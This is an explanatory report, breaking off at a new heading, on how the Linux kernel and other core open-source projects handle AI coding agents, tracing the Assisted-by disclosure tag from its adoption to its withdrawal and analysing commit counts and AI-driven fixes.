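# AI coding agents in core open-source projects: what maintainers allow and how much agent code gets in

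## Core dependencies, their maintainers and coding agents

A dependency is software that another program needs to build or run. To download a file or encrypt a connection, for example, most programmers use a library, a collection of ready-made functions that someone else looks after, and that library usually has dependencies of its own. A core dependency is an open-source project that a large amount of other software needs. Its maintainers are the people with authority to accept or reject changes to it, and even a very widely used project may have only a handful. Maintainers now have to decide what to do about coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit files and run commands to complete a programming task, usually after a person has started them.

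The Linux kernel controls a computer's hardware and shares it among other programs. It runs on Linux servers and Android phones. OpenSSL is a library for encryption, including the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". curl transfers data over the internet, both as a command-line tool and as a library, libcurl, that other programs build in. Apple has shipped curl in every version of macOS since September 2001 and later adopted libcurl for its phones and watches, as curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg recalls in *25 years on Apple computers* (2026). Stenberg (2025) describes the project as small, with just a few maintainers. Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek* quotes him as saying that curl has more than twenty billion installations. This figure is rough because curl sends no usage data to its makers, and Stenberg says in *[Daniel's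 week] May 8, 2026* (2026) that his graph of installations rests entirely on his own estimates and guesses.

Core projects also depend on each other. Two of the ten flaws that curl disclosed with its September 2026 release concerned its use of OpenSSL, according to the list on the security mailing-list site Openwall (2026). A fault in a low-level project also makes work for the projects that depend on it. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, updated 106 packages in version 13.7. It rebuilt seventeen of them, including the bash shell and Docker, only because of a change in glibc, the C library that most programs on the system use (Help Net Security, *Debian 13.7 ships the fixes behind 92 security advisories, updates 106 packages*, 2026).

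### A commit and its trailers

Most open-source projects keep their code in git, which records each change as a commit containing the altered lines, the author, the person who applied the change, the dates and a message. Some commits, called merge commits, only join two lines of development. Non-merge commits are the sensible unit for counting contributions because they change the code itself.

On GitHub, the site where curl and many other projects work, an outsider proposes commits by opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge them and gives everyone a page on which to discuss them. Kernel developers send patches by email instead. Either way the commit message may end in trailers, structured lines that both people and programs can read. Here is an invented example in the kernel's style:

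```
net: example: reject packets with a zero length field

The parser accepts a length of zero and then reads one byte
before the start of the buffer. Drop such packets.

Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("net: example: add packet parser")
Cc: stable@vger.kernel.org
Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:example-model
Reviewed-by: Ben Okafor <ben@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Ana Lindqvist <ana@example.org>
```

The Fixes line identifies the commit that introduced the fault. Ana uses the Cc line to ask for the fix to go into older kernel releases too. The Assisted-by line discloses the use of an AI tool, under a rule the kernel project adopted and later withdrew. Another trailer, Co-authored-by, can credit a second author, and some coding agents add their own names to it.

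Signed-off-by is the line that matters legally. By adding it, Ana certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a statement that she has the right to submit the code. The wording, which Android copies from the kernel's guide, covers a contribution "created in whole or in part by me". It is hard to say how that phrase applies to code that a model generated. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that only a human can certify the DCO. An agent must not add the line, and the human who adds it takes full responsibility for the contribution.

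Other projects, including OpenSSL, use a Contributor License Agreement (CLA), a signed contract that sets the legal terms for contributing code. Contributors sign a CLA before the project accepts their code, whereas they add a DCO statement to every commit.

### From proposal to an operator's machine

The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes how a patch gets into the kernel. A developer posts the patch to a mailing list, such as the one for networking, and revises it after other developers comment. The maintainer of that subsystem (area of the kernel) then accepts it into a separate copy of the code. From there it goes into linux-next, a tree in which developers test pending changes together. Only Linus Torvalds can merge patches into mainline, the repository from which releases come, but he trusts the subsystem maintainers' judgement on nearly every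 patch. In the old release 2.6.38, he chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches himself.

How long this takes depends on the kind of change. According to the Linux Kernel Archives' *Active kernel releases*, Torvalds merges new features for two weeks, then about seven weeks go to fixing bugs, so a new release comes out every nine or ten weeks. A feature that just misses the merge window waits seven weeks for the next one and then nine more for the release, nearly four months in all, even if reviewers have no objections left. Large and controversial changes can spend years in review. Ana's patch is a fix, so Torvalds can take it at almost any point in the cycle.

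A fix merged into the mainline Linux kernel still has to reach the kernels people already run. The kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* says a patch can be copied into an older branch only if it or an equivalent is already in mainline, it fixes a real bug, and it is no longer than 100 lines with context. Reviewers get 48 hours to object. Some branches are "longterm" and receive years of support. Linuxiac's *Linux 6.18 Is Now Listed as the New Long-Term Support Kernel* describes them as the foundation for distributions, hardware vendors and embedded systems.

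A distribution packages the kernel with thousands of other programs into a system that people can install. Distributions differ widely in how quickly they adopt new kernels. Debian 13 uses the longterm kernel 6.12, which dates from November 2024 (Thomas-Krenn, *Linux longterm kernel versions*). Its users get backported fixes, but most new kernel features wait for a later Debian release. openSUSE Tumbleweed updates continuously. In October 2026, it shipped three updates of kernel 7.2 and then moved to 7.3.0 (DeMaio, 2026, *Tumbleweed Monthly Update*).

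Even security fixes can be slow to reach Debian's stable releases. curl's September 2026 release fixed a memory error in how it handles HTTP/2, a version of the web's transfer protocol. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* (a CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw) shows the fix in Debian's testing and unstable branches, with both stable releases still vulnerable and the flaw classed as a "minor issue". For another flaw from the same batch, Debian's *CVE-2026-13608* shows the same split after testing had moved to curl 8.23.0, which came out on 14 October, so the stable release was at least six weeks behind. The delay is mostly deliberate, since backporting a fix to an older version can break something, and Debian's users pick a stable release because little in it changes.

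Projects release fixes for serious flaws faster, partly because a published fix also shows attackers where to look. Patches from the kernel's security team skip the normal review cycle for stable branches. For curl, Stenberg (2026) announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that version 8.23.0 would come out a few weeks early because of a HIGH-severity flaw, only the third since 2021. The project kept the details secret until release day but told a mailing list of distributions in advance. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* explains that a malicious server could corrupt the memory of a client that was uploading a file to it, and that the discoverer had run code on the client this way.

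Nobody in particular may be responsible for updating an installed copy of a library. In August 2026 staff at a large US power infrastructure company asked the curl project to upgrade a vulnerable libcurl.dll they had found in a Windows system folder. Stenberg had to refuse, as he recounts in *There's a libcurl.dll in my system32*. Thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, many install their own copy, and only whoever built that file could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which application had put it there.

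A feature that an agent helped write this year may run on Tumbleweed within weeks but not reach a Debian server until the server's next major upgrade. An agent-assisted security fix can reach both quickly, which leaves less time for anyone to review it.

### Four uses of AI

Maintainers treat different uses of AI quite differently, though arguments about "AI in open source" often conflate them. An AI tool can find and report bugs in existing code without contributing any new code. It can also review a patch that somebody else has proposed, which likewise produces only comments that a maintainer may ignore.

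In an AI-assisted commit, a person submits a change after using an AI tool to write a material part of it. That person is the recorded author and, if the project uses the DCO, signs off on the change. In an agent-authored commit, the recorded author is an AI agent's own account, though a person may well have started the agent and checked its work.

The categories overlap, mostly where finding a bug leads to fixing it. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from its scanning service, several with proposed patches. Stenberg reports that a few of the patches were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Under the kernel's guidance, an AI assistant that finds a bug is expected to write the fix in the same session but must not send anything itself.

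Published claims about agent contributions are often too vague to classify. Google says that its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* repeats the figure. The wording does not make clear whether the recorded author of those fixes was the agent or an engineer. A count based on agent accounts would include them only if it was the agent.

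### Which projects count as critical

Any statement about AI code in "critical" software depends on which software is counted as critical, and there is more than one way to make that list. The most mechanical is to count each package's dependents, meaning the packages that rely on it directly or through others. The counts come from package registries, online catalogues such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, in which each package declares which others it needs. One list of the most depended-on packages in sixteen registries comes to 5,682 GitHub repositories.

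Anyone can repeat such a count, but it covers only what registries record. It misses the copy of libcurl inside macOS and the stray file at the power company. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components inside an application, would fill some of the gap. However, six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery found that the vast majority of open-source applications do not ship one, according to Help Net Security.

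The alternative is to ask experts which projects would do the most damage if they failed. Their list will include the kernel and OpenSSL whatever the registries show. But it will also miss projects the experts overlook, which I expect are usually small libraries.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of how much other software depends on a project. Users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. A tutorial can collect many stars even if no software depends on it, while thousands of applications may depend on a small parsing library whose page their developers have never visited. The findings of a study of AI use in popular repositories may therefore reveal little about core dependencies, even if the study is sound.

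### What maintainers allow, and how much agent code enters

Researchers can learn what maintainers allow mostly by reading project rules and watching how maintainers apply them. The rules don't show how much agent code gets in, because contributors can use a tool without mentioning it. Measuring that requires counting AI-assisted and agent-authored commits. The amount matters because a systematic fault in one widely used model could appear in many packages at once, even if their maintainers have no contact with each other.

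The counts mostly measure the declared share, which is the percentage of commits that carry an explicit, machine-readable mark of AI use, such as a trailer or an agent's account name. Estimating actual use also requires the disclosure rate, the fraction of AI-assisted commits whose authors declare the AI use. If a project's declared share is 4% and authors declare half of their AI-assisted commits, the true share is 8%. If they declare one in ten, it is 40%. Anyone who can run a script can get the declared share from git history, but the history doesn't record the disclosure rate.

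## The Linux kernel's disclosure rule, from adoption to withdrawal

In April 2026, the Linux kernel project began asking contributors, through its documentation, to mark AI-assisted patches with an Assisted-by trailer (kernel developers call trailers "tags") so that the git history would record the use of AI. In October, the project's senior maintainers agreed to drop this request.

Much of what outsiders know about this comes from Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, so patches to the policy pass through him. He also edits LWN, the news site that counted the tags and reported on the maintainers' closed meetings. Developers' public emails fit his reporting, but press accounts of those meetings mostly repeat it.

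### The patch in 6.15 and the argument it started

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, gave a talk about using large language models (LLMs, the AI systems inside coding agents) for kernel work. According to LWN, he saw LLMs as the next generation of compilers, which some programmers would sneer at before adopting them. He also revealed that an LLM had written one of his patches, which was already in the kernel. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that this surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

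The patch had gone into version 6.15. Tom's Hardware, in an article that SoylentNews reposted, says the LLM wrote all of it, including the commit message. The code worked but caused a slowdown that review and testing had missed. Torvalds conceded that nobody had reviewed the patch properly, partly because it carried no label.

Levin had broken no disclosure rule, because the kernel didn't have one. One regression is also weak evidence about LLM code in general, since handwritten patches cause regressions too. Still, it was awkward that experienced reviewers had not noticed, and that Torvalds thought a label would have made a difference.

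Within weeks there were two proposals for a label. Gilbert (2025), in *(AI?) Tool disclosure tag*, proposed a Generated-by line for patches in which an automated system had produced a substantial part. He meant it to cover older tools such as Coccinelle, which rewrites C code by matching patterns, and he wanted the commit message to include the prompt where possible. Levin preferred the existing Co-developed-by trailer, but the kernel normally requires a Signed-off-by from the co-developer with it, which an LLM can't give. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested Assisted-by.

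The developers Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes thought it premature to merge Levin's instructions for coding assistants, because doing so would suggest that the kernel project welcomed LLM-written patches when nobody had yet decided whether it did. Al Viro called the tools "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending in machine-generated patches they didn't understand. A ban never had much support, though. Kees Cook thought it unenforceable. Mark Brown expected people to use the tools without saying so whatever the rule was, and saw that as a reason to encourage openness.

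Supporters of putting the disclosure in the commit itself wanted to be able to trace problems to a tool. Steve Rostedt argued that if one tool turned out to introduce a particular kind of bug, developers could look for the pattern in everything it had touched. Laurent Pinchart made the same point about copyright problems. Ryabitsev wanted the information in the cover letter, the introductory email that a developer sends with a series of patches, which reviewers read but git does not store with the commits. Jakub Kicinski agreed that tool use mattered only during review and called anything more permanent free advertising. Corbet judged in August 2025 that most developers favoured the commit, but fourteen months later the project adopted Ryabitsev's position.

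Nobody settled how much help from an AI tool contributors should have to disclose. Levin asked whether code completion counted, and Rostedt proposed requiring disclosure once the AI creates an algorithm. A draft of the rules circulated in November listed "Assisted-by: AI" as a bad example because it was too vague. Cook liked the rest of the draft but wanted the attribution part left out until the maintainers could discuss it in person.

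### The rules that shipped with 7.0

They talked in Tokyo that December at the Maintainers Summit, a yearly invitation-only meeting of about thirty kernel developers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) summarises the outcome: a human must take responsibility for every patch, purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to document this without committing anyone to enforce it. Even then, Torvalds doubted that disclosure needed its own tag and thought a note in the commit message would be enough.

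Levin posted his text before the end of the month. *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation* created the policy document and added a pointer to it in the kernel's README file, so that AI tools could read the rules. Stoakes wanted language aimed at "AI slop", the common name for careless machine-made submissions. Torvalds answered in January that documentation would never fix slop, because the people who send it don't label their patches (Linux Stans, a Linux news site, reported the exchange). The document came out with kernel 7.0 on 12 April 2026.

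Its first rule is that only humans can add the Signed-off-by line and take on the responsibility that comes with it. The person who signs off also has to review all the AI-generated code and make sure it meets the licensing requirements.

All code must be compatible with GPL-2.0-only, meaning version 2 of the GNU General Public License without the option to use a later version. Files must also carry the right SPDX identifier, a standard machine-readable line that names the licence. Contributors can check compatibility fairly easily for code they copy from another project, but it is hard to see how anyone could check it for LLM output, since the contributor doesn't know which training texts the model may be reproducing. When Michal Hocko asked in 2025 how maintainers were supposed to judge this, Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off covers it. Corbet pointed out at the time that submitters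 are unlikely to know any better than maintainers do. The rule usefully settles who is responsible if a problem turns up, but it does little to prevent one.

The third rule was the tag, in this format:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The document's example was "Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse", where the last two words name specialised analysis tools. Contributors were not to list basic tools such as compilers and editors. The stated purpose was to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process". The attribution section didn't specify how much help required a tag, and the format had no place to describe what the AI had done. A contributor who used an LLM to translate a commit message into English could therefore use the same tag as one who had it write a driver.

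In March, Levin also proposed adding support for the new tag to checkpatch, the script that developers run on a patch to find formatting errors (Levin 2026, *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag*). Such a script can check whether a tag is well formed, but it can't detect that one is missing.

### How many commits carried the tag

Corbet and LWN published four counts between April and October 2026.

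| Commits counted | Published | Tagged | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 7.0 | April | 31 | 14,251 | 0.2% |
| linux-next, waiting for 7.1 | April | 105 | over 12,000 | under 0.9% |
| 7.2-rc1 | July | 706 | roughly 14,000 | about 5% |
| 7.3 through rc7 | October | 1,884 | 18,533 | 10.2% |

*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026) gives the two April counts. Corbet gave the July figure in an email as 706 commits, about 5% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 14,000. LWN made the last count, and Linux Stans reports it. All of the totals are non-merge commits, except perhaps the implied July total. The "rc" versions are release candidates, which Torvalds publishes for testing before a release. The first one closes the merge window, so the count for 7.2 leaves out the weeks of fixes that followed, while the count for 7.3 includes nearly all the fixes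 for that release.

The tagged share rose more than fortyfold in six months, but nobody can say how much of the rise came from growth in AI use. Developers wrote most of the patches in the first count before any released kernel contained the rule, so 0.2% is a poor baseline. After that, probably more contributors used LLMs and more learned about the tag. Corbet wrote in April that many contributors were wrongly leaving out the tag, and LWN wrote in October that the real share was surely much higher than 10%.

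Some tags were also removed after submission. When Corbet (2026) proposed a revised tag format on the mailing list in July, he noted that at least one maintainer was deleting tags from patches before applying them. A contributor could therefore follow the rule and still have no disclosure in the git history. The number of tags lost this way is unknown. A smaller error in the other direction is that some tagged commits may have had only trivial AI help, and so would not count as AI-assisted, which requires AI help with a material part of the change. The 10.2% is still the best available figure for declared AI use in the kernel, but it is almost certainly well below actual use.

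### July 2026: advertising, stripped tags and "enforce or drop"

Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, opened the dispute on 1 July. In Brauner (2026), *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, he complained that the git history had become something like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies and their proprietary models, and he could not see what the project got in return. His patch shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", so reviewers would still know to take care. He wrote that he would rather have dropped disclosure altogether, because most people other than core contributors ignored the rule anyway.

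Corbet (2026) replied within minutes with the two reasons he remembered for naming models. A court might rule against a particular LLM on copyright, and the project could then find the affected commits. Or an LLM might turn out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. He said he couldn't guess whether either would ever prove useful. But he agreed that something had to change about compliance, and said the choice was to get serious about enforcement or drop the rule, since "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful".

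The next day Jeff Layton of Red Hat posted a patch that removed the requirement. He gave three reasons: not everyone followed the rule, it advertised proprietary products, and nobody had made clear why the project wanted the data. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, asked him not to remove it. In the exchange that Layton (2026) quotes, Kroah-Hartman responded to the first point by saying that the project should get people to follow the rule. On the second, he said he didn't care what name contributors put in the tag, because he only wanted to know that someone had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly. He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his subsystems.

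Some proposals fell between these positions. Brauner (2026) suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem's maintainers decide whether to require attribution. He was replying to a colleague who cared more about how much of a patch the LLM had written than about which LLM it was. Ryabitsev had been experimenting with a tag that listed the uses, such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and found it easy to teach an agent to write it. This would have fixed the worst fault of the original format, but he did not press for it.

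On 22 July Corbet prepared Brauner's shorter tag for merging but hesitated to apply it. He did not think it was his job to set policy, so he asked the Technical Advisory Board, the elected group of kernel developers that the document had come from, whether it agreed. He also asked whether the change would be enough to stop the maintainer who was stripping tags. Hildenbrand and Mauro Carvalho Chehab approved the patch. By October Linuxiac was calling the tag "Assisted-by: LLM", which suggests that the short form had been adopted and that the project had already given up tracing individual models.

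### The Prague decision and Pinchart's objection

The 2026 Maintainers Summit met in Prague on 8 October. According to Linux Stans's account of the LWN report, Corbet repeated that the project should enforce the requirement or drop it, and Brauner again called the tag pointless. Shuah Khan still found it useful. Torvalds thought that many people were ashamed to admit to using the tools, and worried that a mandatory tag might scare them off altogether. The graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag. Arnd Bergmann took the idea fairly seriously, as a way to decide whom to spend time helping.

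Those in the room agreed to drop the tag, but LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post highly critical of the decision, quotes LWN's report as saying that "maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created". The suggestion was to put this information in the cover letter. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is therefore right about the formal requirement but rather misleading about what maintainers expect.

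Levin, who had written the rule, posted the patch to remove it the next day. In his revised version, described in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, he argued that many contributors didn't know about the tag and others left it out on purpose, so maintainers couldn't conclude anything reliable from its absence. The patch also removed the tag from checkpatch. Kroah-Hartman, the tag's main defender in July, now supported removing it.

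Laurent Pinchart opposed removing the tag unless another disclosure requirement replaced it. He expected submitters to push back if maintainers asked about AI use without a rule requiring disclosure. His main argument was that a policy is worth having even if some people cheat, because other contributors then know what the project wants. The kernel has always had contributors who ignore its rules, and has always rejected their work. At the Summit, he had also asked Torvalds to confirm that the project was not trying to push out developers who choose not to use LLMs, and Torvalds did.

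Torvalds replied on 13 October with heavy sarcasm. He wrote that if using a tool shows that someone doesn't understand the code, kernel developers should give up compilers and work in assembler. They should also write commit messages without a text editor, since the backspace key hides their mistakes. He would not accept rules against using tools for a given task, but he wrote, "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

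This is a good argument against a ban, but Pinchart only wanted contributors to disclose AI use. A project can require disclosure and still accept every patch that passes review, as the kernel had been doing since April. Torvalds's worry about shame comes closer to answering him. If contributors expect hostility for admitting AI use, a disclosure rule discourages the tools even though it formally allows them.

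Torvalds had disclosed his own use in prose that same week. On 11 October, a patch series that speeds up reading from the kernel's cache of file contents appeared in a branch of his repository. According to Linux Stans, he wrote in his description of the series that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written the code, the test programs and the first draft of the text, and had done the review, all under his direction. His description is more informative than any Assisted-by tag was, but a script would have trouble counting disclosures in this form.

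### What the document asks for now

In mid-October Linuxiac described the removal as unmerged. By early November the *AI Coding Assistants* page in the Linux kernel documentation no longer had an attribution section or mentioned Assisted-by, so the change has evidently been merged. The page keeps its rules on sign-off, human review and GPL-2.0-only licensing. It also still links to separate guidelines on generated content, which Levin's proposal did not change.

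The page now also has a procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. The assistant must first read the whole process documentation, not just fragments found by keyword search. For any bug that isn't trivial, it must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, and it must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must build and verify any fix, and say explicitly if it could not build or test the fix or could not reproduce the bug. This last requirement is also a disclosure rule, and probably a better one for reviewers, since an untested fix needs a closer look whoever wrote it. According to Batt, in *As distros debate using AI code*, more guidance for agents may follow in version 7.5.

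### Did the tag help reviewers?

The argument from low compliance is strong, though limited. Suppose half of the commits in 7.3 were AI-assisted. With 10% of all commits tagged, about 44% of the untagged ones would be AI-assisted too. Reviewers learned something definite from a tag, but for the nine patches in ten without one, they were hardly better informed than before. The problem gets worse as the true share rises.

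The tag also tended to draw extra scrutiny to the patches that needed it least, because contributors who read and follow the documentation are likely to be careful in other ways. Maintainers most need information about contributors they don't know, and there are more of these than ever, with 489 people making their first contribution in 7.0 and nearly 800 in 7.3. If Brauner was right that few people outside the core contributors followed the rule, the tag gave maintainers the least information about these newcomers.

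Contributors who disclosed AI use also faced slower or more sceptical reviews. One developer argued in the July thread that hiding it has consequences too, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will be stricter with anyone who deceives them. That matters to a regular contributor who gets caught, but less to someone who sends one patch and disappears. Gleixner's joke tag would at least have encouraged honest disclosure, since contributors would have been glad to say they had written a patch by hand, though it would also have given others a reason to claim this falsely.

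The project barely tried enforcement, so none of this shows that it would have failed. Few maintainers were asking submitters whether they had used AI. The tagged share had roughly doubled between July and October, and better compliance may well explain some of the increase. Another developer in the July discussion of Layton's patch suggested having the kernel's automated reviewer, Sashiko, look for signs of machine-written patches and add a warning. The developer said that bad ones are usually easy to spot from their overblown descriptions and pointless renaming of variables. Such a check might catch slop, but it would not have caught Levin's patch in 6.15, which got past the reviewers because it looked fine.

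Reviewers, then, lose little when disclosure moves to the cover letter, provided that contributors keep disclosing. Kubernetes, the system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to credit it in trailers, according to an LWN passage quoted in the July thread. The kernel dropped the trailer without adding an equivalent disclosure requirement to the document, and Pinchart complained about that omission.

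### What outsiders lose

People who don't review patches lose more than reviewers do. In September Torvalds remarked, mostly as a joke, that AI was an easy thing to blame for the unusually large second release candidate of 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag that people could have used to test this. Anyone with a copy of the repository could have compared the tagged commits in that release candidate with those in earlier ones. The comparison would have provided some evidence, though weak evidence because of all the untagged AI use.

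Cover letters are a poor substitute for this purpose. They remain on public mailing lists, but a researcher would have to match each letter to the commits that were eventually merged and then interpret free text. Developers also often send a single patch without a cover letter. Tag counts from after October 2026 are not comparable with earlier ones. If the tagged share falls in later kernels, the most likely cause is that contributors have stopped adding the tag because they are no longer asked to.

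LPAR complains of lost accountability, since when someone finds a terrible defect in the kernel, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM wrote it. The loss is real but limited, because at most one commit in ten had the tag to begin with. US guidance asks people who register a partly AI-generated work to identify the human-authored parts. In the same post, LPAR infers from this that a kernel with unmarked AI code will lose its copyright protection in the US, and with it the force of the GPL. The guidance as quoted doesn't support that conclusion. It describes how to fill in an application, and it still lets people claim their own contributions. An Assisted-by tag would not have satisfied it either, since the tag never showed which lines a person had written.

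In November Stoakes stopped reviewing code outside the areas he maintains because he could no longer keep up with the volume of AI-made patches. CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026) reported this and claimed that AI creates up to 25% of proposed changes to the kernel, the first widely reported figure after the withdrawal. The article gives no basis for the number, which could be too high or much too low. The git history can no longer provide even a minimum count for kernels after 7.3.

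## AI-driven fixes and review in the Linux kernel

Now that the Assisted-by tag is gone, people can track AI use across the whole kernel only through indirect signs. The number of commits rose sharply in 2026, and Linus Torvalds attributes much of the rise to AI tools in his release announcements. He is probably right, but neither the commit counts nor his announcements show how much of the code those tools wrote.

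### Growth in commits

Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* gives the number of commits in every merge window since version 3.1 in 2011. These are the last five:

| Kernel | Commits in merge window | Change from previous window |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 12,468 | -6% |
| 7.1 | 13,963 | +12% |
| 7.2 | 14,395 | +3% |
| 7.3 | 16,267 | +13% |
| 7.4 | 19,671 | +21% |

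The 7.0 merge window was ordinary in size, and the 7.1 and 7.2 windows were within the range of the previous ten years. The 7.3 window beat the old record, set by 6.7, by only 64 commits. But 6.7 was a special case because it included 2,800 commits from the entire development history of the bcachefs filesystem, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*. The 7.4 window was far larger than any before it. Phoronix counted its commits a few hours before it closed, and TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) gives a final total of 19,780.

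These figures are higher than LWN's for the same periods because they include merge commits, which git records each time Torvalds pulls in a subsystem's branch. For the 7.2 window, LWN counted 13,412 non-merge commits, about 7% fewer than Phoronix. For the whole 7.3 cycle, from the 7.2 release to the 7.3 release, Phoronix reports 20,260 commits, the first total above 20,000. Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* reports 18,765 non-merge commits for the same cycle.

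The period covered affects commit counts even more than whether merges are included. LWN's total of 14,251 for version 7.0 is larger than Phoronix's 12,468 because it covers the whole cycle, including the weeks of fixes after the merge window. Comparing Phoronix's merge-window count for 7.0 with the full 7.3 cycle would suggest growth of 50% or more, but non-merge commits grew by 32% between the two full cycles.

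The number of developers grew almost as fast. Corbet counted 2,362 for version 7.0, already well above the previous record, and Open Source Watch gives 3,021 for 7.3. The average therefore stayed at about six commits per developer. This is consistent with AI tools making kernel patches easier to produce, so that many more people send a few each. It fits less well with established developers using agents to multiply their output, although some could be doing so without changing the average much.

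### What Torvalds attributes to AI

In April, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.0* that he suspected AI tools would keep finding corner cases for a while, and that the stream of small fixes might be the "new normal". By late May, he was complaining about it. In an announcement reposted by Schestowitz (2026) as *Linux 7.1-rc5*, Torvalds said the release candidate was too big and full of trivial driver fixes, including several series triggered by AI code review. Release candidates are for fixing regressions, which are things that used to work but have broken. He asked maintainers to leave unimportant fixes to long-standing bugs for the next merge window, since even a trivial fix has some chance of breaking something.

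On 9 August, Torvalds wrote that many of the fixes in 7.2-rc7 came from review by various AI tools (TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*). In October, he described commit counts as normal for the "AI normal", with many small corrections to error paths, the code that runs only when something has gone wrong (Phoronix's *Linux 7.3-rc6 Released*). AI review is likely to find old bugs in error paths because ordinary use seldom runs that code.

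He was happier about 7.4. *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations* (Larabel, 2026) quotes him as much preferring AI-triggered work in the merge window to a flood of late fixes. Some of the increase in the 7.4 window therefore probably comes from a change in when patches were merged. For example, Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel* reports that the networking maintainers moved more than 50 fixes from 7.3 to 7.4 because there were too many to take late in the cycle. Fifty patches explain little of an increase of 3,400, but other subsystems may have done the same. A count for the whole 7.4 cycle will measure growth better than the merge window count.

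As a second, smaller reason, Torvalds said that developers expected 7.4 to be the next long-term-support (LTS) release and like to get their features into a kernel that people will use for years. Root.cz's *Prodloužení doby podpory pro linuxová jádra 6.6, 6.12 a 6.18* names the six kernels with long-term support: 5.10, 5.15, 6.1, 6.6, 6.12 and 6.18. In Phoronix's list, only 5.10 among these had a larger merge window than both the release before it and the release after it. An LTS rush could have added some commits to 7.4, but such a rush has rarely been visible in earlier totals.

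AMD graphics register definitions make up a third of the 7.4 patch by size. They inflate the number of changed lines but hardly affect the number of commits.

### Who wrote the fixes

A fix that Torvalds calls AI-driven can come about in several ways. An AI tool may report a bug to a maintainer, who then writes the fix by hand. The tool may write the fix itself, for a person to check and submit. Or it may suggest a fix so poor that someone has to rewrite it. Torvalds says this happens often, according to It's FOSS. Each adds one commit to the total, so the total doesn't show how many fixes came about each way.

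AI tools sometimes lead to commits that add no code. In late November, Greg Kroah-Hartman sent Torvalds a patch that deleted vme_user, a driver nobody used any more. The only role LLMs played was that they kept finding supposed security bugs in the driver, and he wanted to stop them wasting people's time (OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026)).

Press reports disagree about whether AI tools write the fixes or only find the bugs. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* says that AI tools find the bugs and humans then write the fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* calls a similar set of fixes "AI-written". Torvalds had said only that AI fixes drove much of the work. TechRadar's version can't be right for every fix, since contributors had marked about 5% of the commits in the 7.2 window as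 AI-assisted. In May, daily.dev listed fixes to graphics drivers, Bluetooth and other areas that people had made with GitHub Copilot or Claude Code. On 1 November, the maintainer of the real-time clock drivers still had "multiple sets of LLM generated fixes" to review, according to OpenNET.

On 3 August, shortly before Linux 7.2 came out, the kernel developer Tony Luck noted that a record 29% of the non-merge commits in that cycle had a Fixes line, which identifies the earlier commit that introduced the fault. The figure, from the blog hyrax.dev, suggests that repairing known faults has become a larger part of kernel work, as one would expect if AI tools are finding many old bugs. But the line doesn't show who or what wrote the repair, and some of the increase may come from people or their tools adding it more reliably. Even if every commit with an Assisted-by tag had been a fix, those commits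 would have made up only about a sixth of the commits with a Fixes line. The rest could be handwritten, or AI-assisted without a tag.

Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain networking, gives a more direct estimate of how much AI-driven work gets in, because he reads the patches. In one batch, his subsystem merged 632 patches as fixes for the current release and 648 for the next one. Open Source Watch quotes him as saying that a third to a half of the 648 "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". That would be 216 to 324 patches. He is still judging by eye, and it is again unclear from "AI-driven" whether AI or people wrote the patches.

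### Where maintainers use AI themselves

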